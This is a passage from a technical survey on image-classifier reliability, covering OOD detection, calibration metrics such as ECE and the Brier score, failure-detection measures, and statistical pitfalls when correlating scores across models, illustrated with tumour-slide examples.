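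These arguments show that a classifier can't guarantee good detection, but not that detection usually fails. Krumpl and colleagues found that, with the standard ResNet-50, all 21 detectors were significantly better than chance even at telling misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A developer can use a detector that works on the relevant images even if it isn't guaranteed to work on others.

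The way researchers choose unfamiliar images can also bias a comparison. ImageNet-O, a widely used test set, contains images that are particularly hard for ResNet-50 to detect with softmax. Of the 525 models that Galil and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 did worst on it. This is weak evidence of how ResNet-50 would compare on images chosen without reference to it, because difficulty depends heavily on the model. Most unfamiliar classes fell at every level of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, for one model or another. A few were hard for all of them. Every model labelled more than half the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a familiar species that looks almost identical.

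Familiar test images can be unrealistic too, because they usually vary less than the images in use. In 2022, researchers built versions of CIFAR and ImageNet test sets with realistic changes in conditions, and detectors that used strong pre-trained features did much worse on them. The formula for combining AUROCs works for any division of the familiar images, so it can show how this could affect a hospital. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90 for slides from the old scanner and 60 for slides from the new one, each compared with type C. If the new scanner produces 10% of the familiar slides, the overall AUROC is 87. If it produces half of them, the AUROC is 75. A test with only slides from the old scanner would have given 90. None of these figures reflects how rare type C is, which also affects how many flags are correct.

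Vision-language models such as CLIP can recognise many things that are not on a particular list of classes, so the list no longer separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 such models on images of 560 concepts. They counted an image as recognised if the model's score for the match between the image and the concept's name exceeded a threshold set separately for each model. The share of images recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. It averaged 73.6% for models released in 2022 and 62.9% for those released in 2023, so it did not rise steadily with newer models.

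The results from Luo and colleagues show that an image can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. They measured recognition, not OOD detection, so we can't tell from their results how well these models would flag an unknown class. A hospital still has to define "unfamiliar" by the labels it allows the model to use. If type C is not among them, the model should flag a type C slide even if it saw thousands of similar slides during pre-training.

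## Accuracy, calibration and the recognition of errors

A hospital can use a classifier's confidence in two ways. A pathologist may treat a label with confidence 0.9 as right nine times in ten, which requires good calibration. The hospital may also send the slides with the lowest confidence to a pathologist, which requires good failure detection: wrong answers must get lower confidence than right ones. A classifier can be good at one of these and bad at the other, and you can't tell which from its test accuracy.

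### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ using labelled images that the model was not trained on, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood. Values of $T$ above 1 lower the confidence and values below 1 raise it. The logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example gave "healthy" a confidence of 0.84. With $T = 2$ they become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.63. The order of the logits stays the same, so the label doesn't change.

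Temperature scaling also does little for failure detection. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so dividing by $T$ never changes which of two slides has the higher confidence. With three or more classes, the order can change. Suppose one slide has the logits 10, 9 and 0, and another has 1.8, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75 at $T = 1$, but 0.62 and 0.55 at $T = 2$, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the second slide's two weak alternatives. Such reversals could improve or worsen failure detection. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that temperature scaling did not improve it.

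### Calibration and discrimination in the Brier score

A model that gives every slide a confidence equal to its own average accuracy has an ECE of 0, but its confidence says nothing about which answers are wrong. The Brier score can separate these two properties. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Group the $n$ predictions by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ predictions with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

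$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first term measures calibration and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The second measures discrimination, or how much accuracy differs between the groups, and a larger value lowers the score. The last term depends only on accuracy.

The table compares four invented models that each label 70 of 100 slides correctly, so the last term is always 0.21. The AUROC is for failure detection.

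| Model | Confidence | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on every slide | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 on 50 slides (45 right), 0.5 on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.8 on the same two groups | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.6 on the 70 right answers, 0.5 on the 30 wrong ones | 0.187 | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

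Suppose a pathologist has time to check 30 slides and picks the ones with the lowest model confidence. The pathologist would find all 30 mistakes with model D, 15 on average with B or C, and nine on average with A, the same as for slides picked at random. However, A has a perfect ECE and D has the worst of the four.

The Brier score ranks C below A, although C is more useful for finding mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticise using such scores to judge failure detection because the scores combine the ranking of predictions with calibration.

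Poor calibration is easier to fix after training than poor discrimination. A developer with enough labelled slides could replace C's confidences of 0.99 and 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.5, which would turn C into B. Replacing confidences can't help A, because A gives every slide the same one.

### How accuracy and binning affect ECE

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the two are equal, so its ECE can't exceed its error rate. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of 0.40 if its accuracy is 60%, and 0.01 if its accuracy is 99%. A study of weak and strong models that were all 100% confident would therefore find that ECE improves with accuracy, even though confidence would be the same for right and wrong predictions and so couldn't help find mistakes.

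Wide bins make ECE too low when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 100 slides a confidence of 0.85 and gets 95 of them right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 right. If both groups fall in one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, and the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence, the ECE is 0.10.

Small samples have the opposite effect. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the measured accuracy in a bin of $m$ predictions with confidence $c$ will differ from $c$ by an average of about

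$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{m}}$$

For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap between accuracy and confidence due to chance at a confidence of 0.8 is about 0.07 for 20 predictions and 0.007 for 2,000. At a confidence of 0.99, it is only about 0.02 for 20 predictions, which again favours accurate models. A hospital that divides 200 labelled slides among ten bins could easily measure an ECE of several hundredths even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

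### Whether more accurate networks are better calibrated

In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed that larger networks tended to be less well calibrated, even as their accuracy improved. The usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, helps explain how this can happen. A network that already labels all its training images correctly can still reduce the loss by making its logits larger. Doubling the logits 3, 1 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, without changing the label. On new images, larger logits also make the network more confident when it is wrong.

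Later networks did not continue this trend. According to Zhu and colleagues, Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that the most recent non-convolutional models were well calibrated, which suggests that a network's architecture has a large effect. Accuracy alone can't determine calibration, since greater accuracy came with worse calibration in one generation of networks but not in another.

Good calibration on familiar images may also disappear under a shift. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration methods generally did worse under shift. This is to be expected for temperature scaling, since developers fit $T$ to the original images. Suppose the tumour classifier's accuracy and average confidence are both 95% on familiar slides. If accuracy falls to 82% on slides from the new scanner and average confidence falls only to 92%, the classifier's ECE on those slides is at least 0.10.

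More recent evidence comes from medical vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,600 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They adapted most of the models by prompt tuning, which adjusts a small set of numbers in the model's input and leaves the network unchanged.

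Sharifdeen and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across datasets for each combination of model and calibration method. The correlation was often negative with temperature scaling, meaning that ECE was lower where accuracy was higher, but it was consistently positive with another method. They conclude that there is no universal trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

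The individual correlations are weak evidence because there were so few datasets. There were only two for X-rays, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The correlations also show only whether a model is better calibrated on the datasets where it is more accurate, whereas a buyer wants to know whether the more accurate of two models is better calibrated on the same data.

The study's average results for eight retinal models, without any added calibration method, are more relevant to the buyer's question. In these results, the sign of the correlation between accuracy and ECE depends on one weak model, MedCLIP, which has 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0.067. Across all eight models, the correlation is −0.65, so the more accurate models look better calibrated. Among the other seven, whose accuracies range from 67% to 69%, it is +0.47. Neither figure is reliable with so few models,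 but the change of sign shows how much the result can depend on which models a study includes.

Some changes to training affected calibration much more than accuracy. The prompt-tuning method PromptSRC had about 72% accuracy on retinal photographs and an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.115, while three other methods had broadly similar accuracy and ECEs between 0.035 and 0.048. Sharifdeen and colleagues also developed a training penalty that widens the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. It lowered ECE from 0.044 to 0.034 for one retinal model, whose accuracy stayed at about 69%, but raised it from 0.070 to 0.099 for a tissue model, again with almost no change in accuracy. The penalty was meant to correct underconfidence, which the retinal models tended to show, but overconfidence was the larger problem in the tissue models.

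Under shift, the eight retinal models' average accuracy fell from 67% to 47%, and their average ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.186. The two sets of averages come from different mixes of datasets, so the size of the change is only approximate. Calibration doesn't always improve with accuracy. MedCLIP's accuracy on X-rays rose from 66% to 79% when the dataset changed, but its ECE also rose, from 0.24 to 0.29. This can happen when a model's confidence is too low, because getting more answers right then widens the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

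A developer also can't rely on familiar images to choose the best calibration method. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods by ECE on familiar images and again on shifted ones, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 30 comparisons, the average tau was −0.06, 17 values were negative, and none showed statistically significant agreement. With only seven methods to rank, agreement had to be strong to reach significance in a single comparison, but an average near zero suggests that results on familiar images were generally little help in predicting the ranking on shifted ones.

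### Two models with similar accuracy and different ECE

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two models with nearly equal accuracy but very different calibration. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters and SmolVLM2-500M has about 500 million, and both can run on modest hardware. Each model answered 2,000 questions about images from the VQAv2 collection and wrote captions for 2,000 photographs from another collection, COCO.

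| Model | Accuracy on VQAv2 | ECE on VQAv2 | Accuracy on COCO | ECE on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.6% | 0.443 | 91.1% | 0.087 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 47.8% | 0.228 | 92.2% | 0.431 |

On both collections, the more accurate model had the higher ECE. Qwen's confidence was above 0.9 for every prediction on both collections, and averaged 0.999 on VQAv2. Its ECE was about equal to its error rate on both, as it would be for any model whose confidence is always close to 1. Its low ECE on COCO therefore doesn't mean that its confidence was more informative there. SmolVLM2 was underconfident on COCO, with most of its confidences between 0.37 and 0.63.

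Erol concludes that Qwen's confidence is useless for deciding which of its answers to accept. This is true at any ordinary threshold, such as 0.9, but very small differences in confidence near 0.999 could still rank right answers above wrong ones. The study did not report a failure-detection AUROC, which would measure this.

The way the study measured confidence may explain much of SmolVLM2's high ECE. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the study took the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence:

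$$\text{conf} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. A photograph can have many correct captions, so low confidence in the wording doesn't necessarily mean low confidence about what the photograph shows. If a model splits its probability evenly between two equally good words at every step, its confidence is 0.5, even if every caption it could write is correct.

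The accuracy figures on COCO are also doubtful because the study counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference caption. A caption that named the dog but described the scene wrongly could pass. The ECEs imply an average confidence of nearly 1 for Qwen and about 0.49 for SmolVLM2. If stricter marking lowered both accuracies to 60%, Qwen's ECE would be about 0.40, while SmolVLM2's could be as low as 0.11. Which model is better calibrated on COCO could therefore depend on how strictly the researcher marks the captions.

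The two models also differ in size, architecture and numerical precision (four bits per weight for Qwen, sixteen for SmolVLM2), so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. Erol cites research suggesting that four-bit compression can improve or worsen calibration, depending on whether the original model was underconfident or overconfident. Huang (2026) warns in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that training a small model to imitate a large one can pass on the large model's accuracy without its calibration, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a compact version of a well-calibrated model is also well calibrated.

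### Better calibration and worse failure detection

Many methods that improve calibration make failure detection worse. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods that others had developed or recommended for improving calibration. The table gives failure-detection AUROCs, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four network designs on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100.

| Training | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer | ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 |
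|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| MixUp | 86.9 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 84.0 |
| Label smoothing | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| Focal loss | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 84.2 |
| CS-KD | 85.9 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| L1 penalty | 87.2 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 88.4 | 82.7 |

Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already labels confidently. CS-KD encourages similar predictions for images of the same class, and the L1 penalty discourages large outputs. Ordinary training had the highest AUROC in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered AUROC the most, while focal loss made little difference.

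These methods can fail because there is more than one way to reduce overconfidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, with an average confidence of 0.98 on its right answers and 0.84 on its wrong ones. Its overall average is 0.95, well above its accuracy. Lowering the two averages to 0.90 and 0.40 would bring the overall average to 0.80, and so would lowering them to 0.81 and 0.76. The first change makes mistakes much easier to spot because it widens the gap between the two averages, while the second narrows the gap and makes them harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration methods often match average confidence to accuracy but separate right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

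The harm also depends on how the hospital uses the model's confidence scores. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 also accepts 45% of its mistakes after ordinary training and 41% after MixUp. MixUp had the better average on this measure for all five networks, although some differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. MixUp's lower AUROC must therefore come from other thresholds.

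A model can still have both good calibration and good failure detection. Zhu and colleagues improved both by training networks whose predictions change little when their weights change slightly. They reasoned that an answer that stays the same under such changes usually has a clear margin over the alternatives. Their method combined two existing techniques for finding such networks, and lowered confidence in wrong answers while largely preserving it in right ones.

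Jaeger and colleagues point out that comparing training strategies by failure-detection AUROC can mislead. Each strategy produces a different set of mistakes, so a strategy can improve its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Suppose a classifier makes five mistakes in 100 predictions and has an AUROC of 0.80. A second classifier makes five mistakes that are just as hard to detect, plus another 15 with lower confidence than any right answer. Its AUROC is 0.95, although its accuracy is only 80%, compared with 95% for the first.

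Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) instead. AURC is the average of the error rates for the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. It therefore depends on both how many mistakes the model makes and how well its confidence separates them from correct answers. For the ten slides used earlier to illustrate ECE, AURC is 0.21. It would have been 0.06 if the three wrong answers had had the lowest confidences.

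The calibration methods also did worse on AURC, where lower is better. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AURC was about 0.010 after ordinary training, 0.015 after MixUp and 0.025 after label smoothing. Extra mistakes that are easy to detect therefore can't explain why the ordinarily trained network had a higher AUROC.

Jaeger and colleagues also compared confidence scores from several research fields under realistic shifts, including new hospitals in Camelyon17 and new cameras in iWildCam, and under artificial corruptions and new classes. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall, so a hospital that wants to find a classifier's mistakes should use it as the baseline for judging more elaborate scores.

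### Calibration and unfamiliar images

ECE is measured only on familiar images, so a model that always states its average accuracy on them as its confidence has an ECE of 0. Its OOD-detection AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives unfamiliar images the same confidence. Temperature scaling can greatly improve ECE while barely changing the AUROC, because it changes the confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images together and leaves their order almost the same.

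Huang makes a stronger claim, that improving calibration on familiar images often makes OOD detection worse, and cites three studies. The titles of two, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) and Wald and colleagues (2021), refer to dataset shift and generalisation across domains, which mainly concern known classes under changed conditions. Only the third title, by Henning and colleagues (2021), mentions OOD detection, and it concerns whether Bayesian networks are inherently good at it. These networks average the predictions of many possible sets of weights. Even if they detect unfamiliar images poorly, that would not by itself show that better calibration was the cause.

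Huang's own experiments support a weaker conclusion. They used CIFAR-100 for the familiar images and TinyImageNet for the unfamiliar ones, and added a penalty for poor calibration to the training loss. The penalty reduced ECE by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by 50% for a Bayesian one. Huang measured OOD detection by the best achievable chance of telling, from the confidence alone, whether an image is familiar:

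$$p_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so $p_d$ ranges from 0.5 to 1 when both kinds of image are equally common. Detection did not necessarily improve as calibration did, particularly for the Bayesian network, so good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. This result doesn't show that good calibration often harms detection.

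There is better evidence that improving detection can worsen calibration. To improve detection, Huang also trained the networks to give low confidence on unlabelled, unfamiliar images. This can make a network's confidence too low on familiar images that resemble them, which worsens its calibration. The method also requires developers to collect images like those they want to detect, which a hospital can't do for a tumour type nobody has anticipated.

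Huang proposes letting the model abstain on images where it predicts that its confidence will be wrong. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and LSUN, a collection of scenes, as the unfamiliar one, a Bayesian network answered only 70% of the familiar images. It classified about 99% of those correctly, with an ECE below 0.01, and its OOD detection was almost perfect. At that rate in a hospital, pathologists would have to read the other 30% of familiar slides themselves.

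*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports that many popular OOD detectors can be poor at finding a classifier's mistakes, as can calibration methods.

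## How the choice of models can create or hide a correlation

Among the eight retinal models in *MVC-Bench*, leaving out one weak model changed the correlation between accuracy and ECE from −0.65 to +0.47. A correlation depends on which models are included, so two studies can measure the same scores correctly and still disagree about whether those scores move together. This can happen when a study mixes different groups of models, covers only a narrow range of scores, trains each model once, or compares scores that share a term.

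### Pooling different groups of models

Suppose a developer trains three tumour classifiers from scratch and fine-tunes three others from a pre-trained network. The calibration score here is 1 − ECE, so higher is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 70%, 72%, 74% | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned | 80%, 82%, 84% | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 |

Within each group, calibration falls by 0.01 for every two-point gain in accuracy, so the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.89. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

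The sign of a correlation is the sign of the sum on the left below, where $x$ is accuracy, $y$ is the calibration score, bars mark averages, and group $g$ has $n_g$ models. The sum splits into a part from differences between the groups and a part from differences within them:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y) = \sum_g n_g(\bar x_g-\bar x)(\bar y_g-\bar y) + \sum_g \sum_{i \in g}(x_i-\bar x_g)(y_i-\bar y_g)$$

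On average, the fine-tuned models are 10 points more accurate and better calibrated by 0.10, which makes the between-group part 1.50. The within-group part is only −0.08, so the total is positive.

A hospital choosing among all six models needs the pooled figure, because a more accurate model is likely to be fine-tuned and therefore better calibrated. A developer who has already decided to fine-tune and is adjusting the settings needs the figure of −1, because the most accurate of the three fine-tuned models is the worst calibrated.

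Even for the hospital, the correlation of +0.89 is less reassuring than it seems. The more accurate model is better calibrated in only nine of the 15 pairs that the six models form. Kendall's tau, which counts pairs and ignores the size of the differences, is 0.20. Studies that report different coefficients can therefore seem to disagree about the same models.

Training strategies do shift whole groups of real models in this way. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, consistently gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary training, adversarial training or pre-training on a larger dataset. The share of distilled models in a study could therefore affect the correlation it finds.

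*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a correlation can depend on the choice of models. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that networks with better adversarial robustness also did better on corrupted images and on images in other styles, such as sketches. Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar set of models, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.69. In their full set of 326 ImageNet models, neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.84 and p = 0.15).

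The relation may have vanished because different groups of models showed opposite trends. Adversarial robustness was negatively correlated with both other scores among convolutional networks and positively correlated with them among transformers. The negative correlation appeared in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet but not in those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. A larger set of models better represents the available models, but its overall correlation may not match the correlation within either family.

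Combining networks of different depths can reverse a correlation. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) examined networks from a contest to predict accuracy, using two measures computed from the networks' weights alone. One, called Alpha, describes the shape of a distribution derived from the weights. Among networks of the same depth, Alpha fell as accuracy rose. But when the paper combined 54 networks of different depths, all trained to read house numbers, Alpha rose with accuracy. The other measure, which describes the overall size of the weights, rose with accuracy among networks of the same depth but fell as accuracy rose in the combined set.

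Pooling can also happen across test sets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the study by Minderer and colleagues mentioned earlier, found that calibration error and classification error rise together over a wide enough range of shifts. Each point in that comparison is one model on one set of images, so part of the trend comes from difficult images, which raise both errors, and not from differences between models. (OODSelect exposed a similar problem within a single test set.)

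Researchers can remove the effect of differences between groups by subtracting each group's average from its scores before computing the correlation. In the example, this changes the correlation from +0.89 to −1. A study of several datasets, like that of Corso and colleagues, needs a similar adjustment before pooling its results, because an easy dataset can raise several scores at once.

### A narrow range of accuracy

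A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose test accuracy and shifted accuracy each have a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied set of models, and their correlation is 0.9. The line relating them then accounts for 81% of the variance in shifted accuracy, and scatter around the line makes up the other 19%.

Another study takes only models with similar test accuracy, so that its standard deviation is 2 points, a fifth of the original. The variance that the line accounts for falls to a twenty-fifth, from 0.81 to 0.032, while the scatter stays at 0.19. The new $R^2$ is $0.032/(0.032+0.19)$, or about 0.15, and the correlation is about 0.38. In general, if the spread shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

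$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

In both studies, the line has a slope of 0.9 and its predictions miss by about 4.4 points (one standard deviation). The smaller study has a lower correlation only because its models differ less in test accuracy. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a model with 10 points more test accuracy than another has a 93% chance of also doing better on shifted images, and a model with 2 points more has a 61% chance.

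The slope therefore helps to interpret a weak correlation, because a narrow range lowers the correlation but does not change the slope, except by chance. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the slopes among modern ImageNet networks were at most 0.05 on four of the six practical tasks, which suggests that the lines really were almost flat on those tasks.

The formula assumes the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, found a case where narrowing the range strengthened the correlation instead. They measured the calibration of 6,466 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Among those with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate networks were clearly better calibrated, but the full set showed no such pattern. One possible reason is that an overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate. Above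 90% accuracy, this keeps its ECE below 10%, but less accurate networks can be either well or badly calibrated.

Selection can even create a correlation if it depends on both scores. For example, four models could cover every combination of high or low accuracy and good or poor calibration, so the two scores are unrelated. If developers release all but the one that is bad at both, the correlation among the remaining three is −0.5. Public collections may have this bias, since people seldom publish a model that does badly on every measure. Tao and colleagues suspect that ignoring poorly performing networks also contributed to the earlier impression that calibration gets worse as networks grow.

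### Noise from random seeds

When a study trains only one network per strategy, chance differences between random seeds blur the relation between the strategies' typical scores. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between strategies and not from chance. If the chance errors in the two scores are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

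where $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation.

The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained give realistic figures for the noise. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Suppose a researcher compares several training strategies whose typical accuracies have standard deviations of 1 point on ordinary images and 3 points on pixelated ones. The reliabilities are

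$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 2.4^2} = 0.61$$

A true correlation of 0.9 would then appear as about 0.70, and a perfect correlation as only 0.78. Training ten networks per strategy and averaging their scores would reduce the variance due to seeds to a tenth, raising the expected correlation in the first case from about 0.70 to 0.87.

Noise lowers the measured correlation more when the strategies have similar accuracies. If their typical accuracies on pixelated images had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability of that score would be 0.15, and the same true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.34.

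Averaging over runs can also test whether noise is causing a weak correlation. When Miller and colleagues did this on Camelyon17, the correlation became stronger for models trained with random colour changes but not for their original models.

The scoring method can also add noise. Tao and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, networks' ECE with 500 bins hardly correlated with their ECE with 100 bins. Temperature scaling probably removes much of the real difference between networks, which makes the effect of the bins more prominent. A score this sensitive to the number of bins is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other metric.

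Noise can also strengthen a correlation if it affects both scores. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* points out that random noise in a model's confidence scores would raise both its classification error and its calibration error. The attenuation formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent.

### Scores that share a term

Researchers often divide shifted accuracy by test accuracy to measure what share of a model's performance remains under a shift. The resulting ratio depends on test accuracy by definition. The four invented models below have unrelated test and shifted accuracies.

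| Test accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ÷ test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.63 |

Test accuracy has a correlation of 0 with shifted accuracy but −0.79 with the ratio. A study that reported only the ratio would seem to show that more accurate models are less robust.

Two ratios with the same denominator can be correlated even when the underlying quantities are unrelated. If three unrelated quantities vary by the same small percentage, dividing two of them by the third gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5.

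Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy under attack, on corrupted images and on images in other styles by the same ordinary test accuracy. The shared denominator tends to push these three scores up or down together, so it can't easily explain why adversarial robustness was unrelated to the other two. They also found that relative accuracy on images in other styles rose with test accuracy. Dividing by test accuracy tends to weaken that relationship, which makes the result more convincing.

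Dividing shifted accuracy by test accuracy doesn't make models with different test accuracies comparable either. In the earlier invented example of accuracy on the line, a model with 60% test accuracy has 43% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.72. A model with 90% test accuracy has 77% shifted accuracy, a ratio of 0.86. The second model has a higher ratio even though both lie exactly on the line and so have no effective robustness.

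A combined score also shares terms with the metrics it combines. Tao and colleagues propose a Harmonic Calibration Score, which in its balanced form is the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 − ECE. If ECE stays at 0.05 while accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.81 to 0.92. The score may be a sensible way to rank models, but its correlation with accuracy wouldn't show that accurate models are better calibrated.

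### Existing models and the effect of one change

Even when a correlation has none of these problems, a developer can't infer from it what a change in training will do. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two explanations for a correlation between a measure and a network's performance. A training setting may change the measure, which then changes performance, or it may change both directly. In the second case, changing the measure by other means would not affect performance.

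"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" tests how well 40 measures predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and on its training images. It uses more than 10,000 networks that vary in seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. To reduce misleading correlations, it computes Kendall's tau within small sets of networks that differ in only one setting, then averages the results. In its example, an imaginary measure that tracks depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth would have a tau of 0.362 over all the networks, but an average of only 0.11 under this method.

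Averages over many kinds of change can still hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 such measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Some did well on average, but each one always predicted the wrong direction for at least one kind of change.

Hesse and colleagues make comparisons that are closer to the choices a developer faces. Across all 326 models, those with higher accuracy tended to have lower calibration error. They also compared groups of similar networks that differed mainly in one aspect of training. Their calibration error combines ECE with a version computed for each class, so the values in the table are much smaller than ordinary ECEs.

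| Change in training | Networks per group | Accuracy | Calibration error | p-value for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 | Below 0.05 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | Below 0.05 |
| Pre-training without labels, then training the whole network | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.2 or above |
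| Pre-training without labels, then training only the last layer | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 | Below 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | Below 0.2 |

For transformers, a larger training set raised accuracy by three points and cut the calibration error by about 40%. Pre-training without labels and then training the whole network raised accuracy by the same amount, with no clear change in calibration. Training only the last layer lowered accuracy by six points, yet calibration seems to have improved. Only some of these results fit the correlation across all 326 models.

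The groups are not perfectly matched, because Hesse and colleagues relied on networks that other people had trained. For example, pre-training without labels often used more images, so its effect may partly come from the extra data. Krumpl and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by keeping the architecture and training images fixed.

The effect of a training change can also depend on the choice of networks. When Hesse and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison with three older convolutional designs, calibration was much better with adversarial training, with an average ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.27 for ordinary training. In their broader comparison of 11 networks per group, calibration was slightly worse with adversarial training, although the evidence is weak and the comparison used the combined calibration error instead of ECE alone. A developer considering adversarial training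 for a tumour classifier would have to train it both ways, preferably with several seeds, and measure the calibration of each version.

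## Studies that score the same models on several measures

Training a classifier several ways and measuring every version is expensive, so developers would like to know in advance which scores tend to rise together. Most research reports only one or two scores per model, and the larger studies that report more have reached different conclusions. Corso and colleagues concluded that five reliability scores are largely independent, while Hesse and colleagues found that most of the qualities they measured improve together.

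### Five scores for 521 models

Corso and colleagues took 234 existing models from the WILDS benchmark and trained another 287. Each model performs one of three tasks: naming animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam), classifying land use (FMoW) or detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17). The researchers chose many of the new models' training settings at random instead of tuning them, and kept even the models that performed badly. They scored each model on five measures. On all five, a higher score is better.

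| Score | How Corso and colleagues calculated it |
|---|---|
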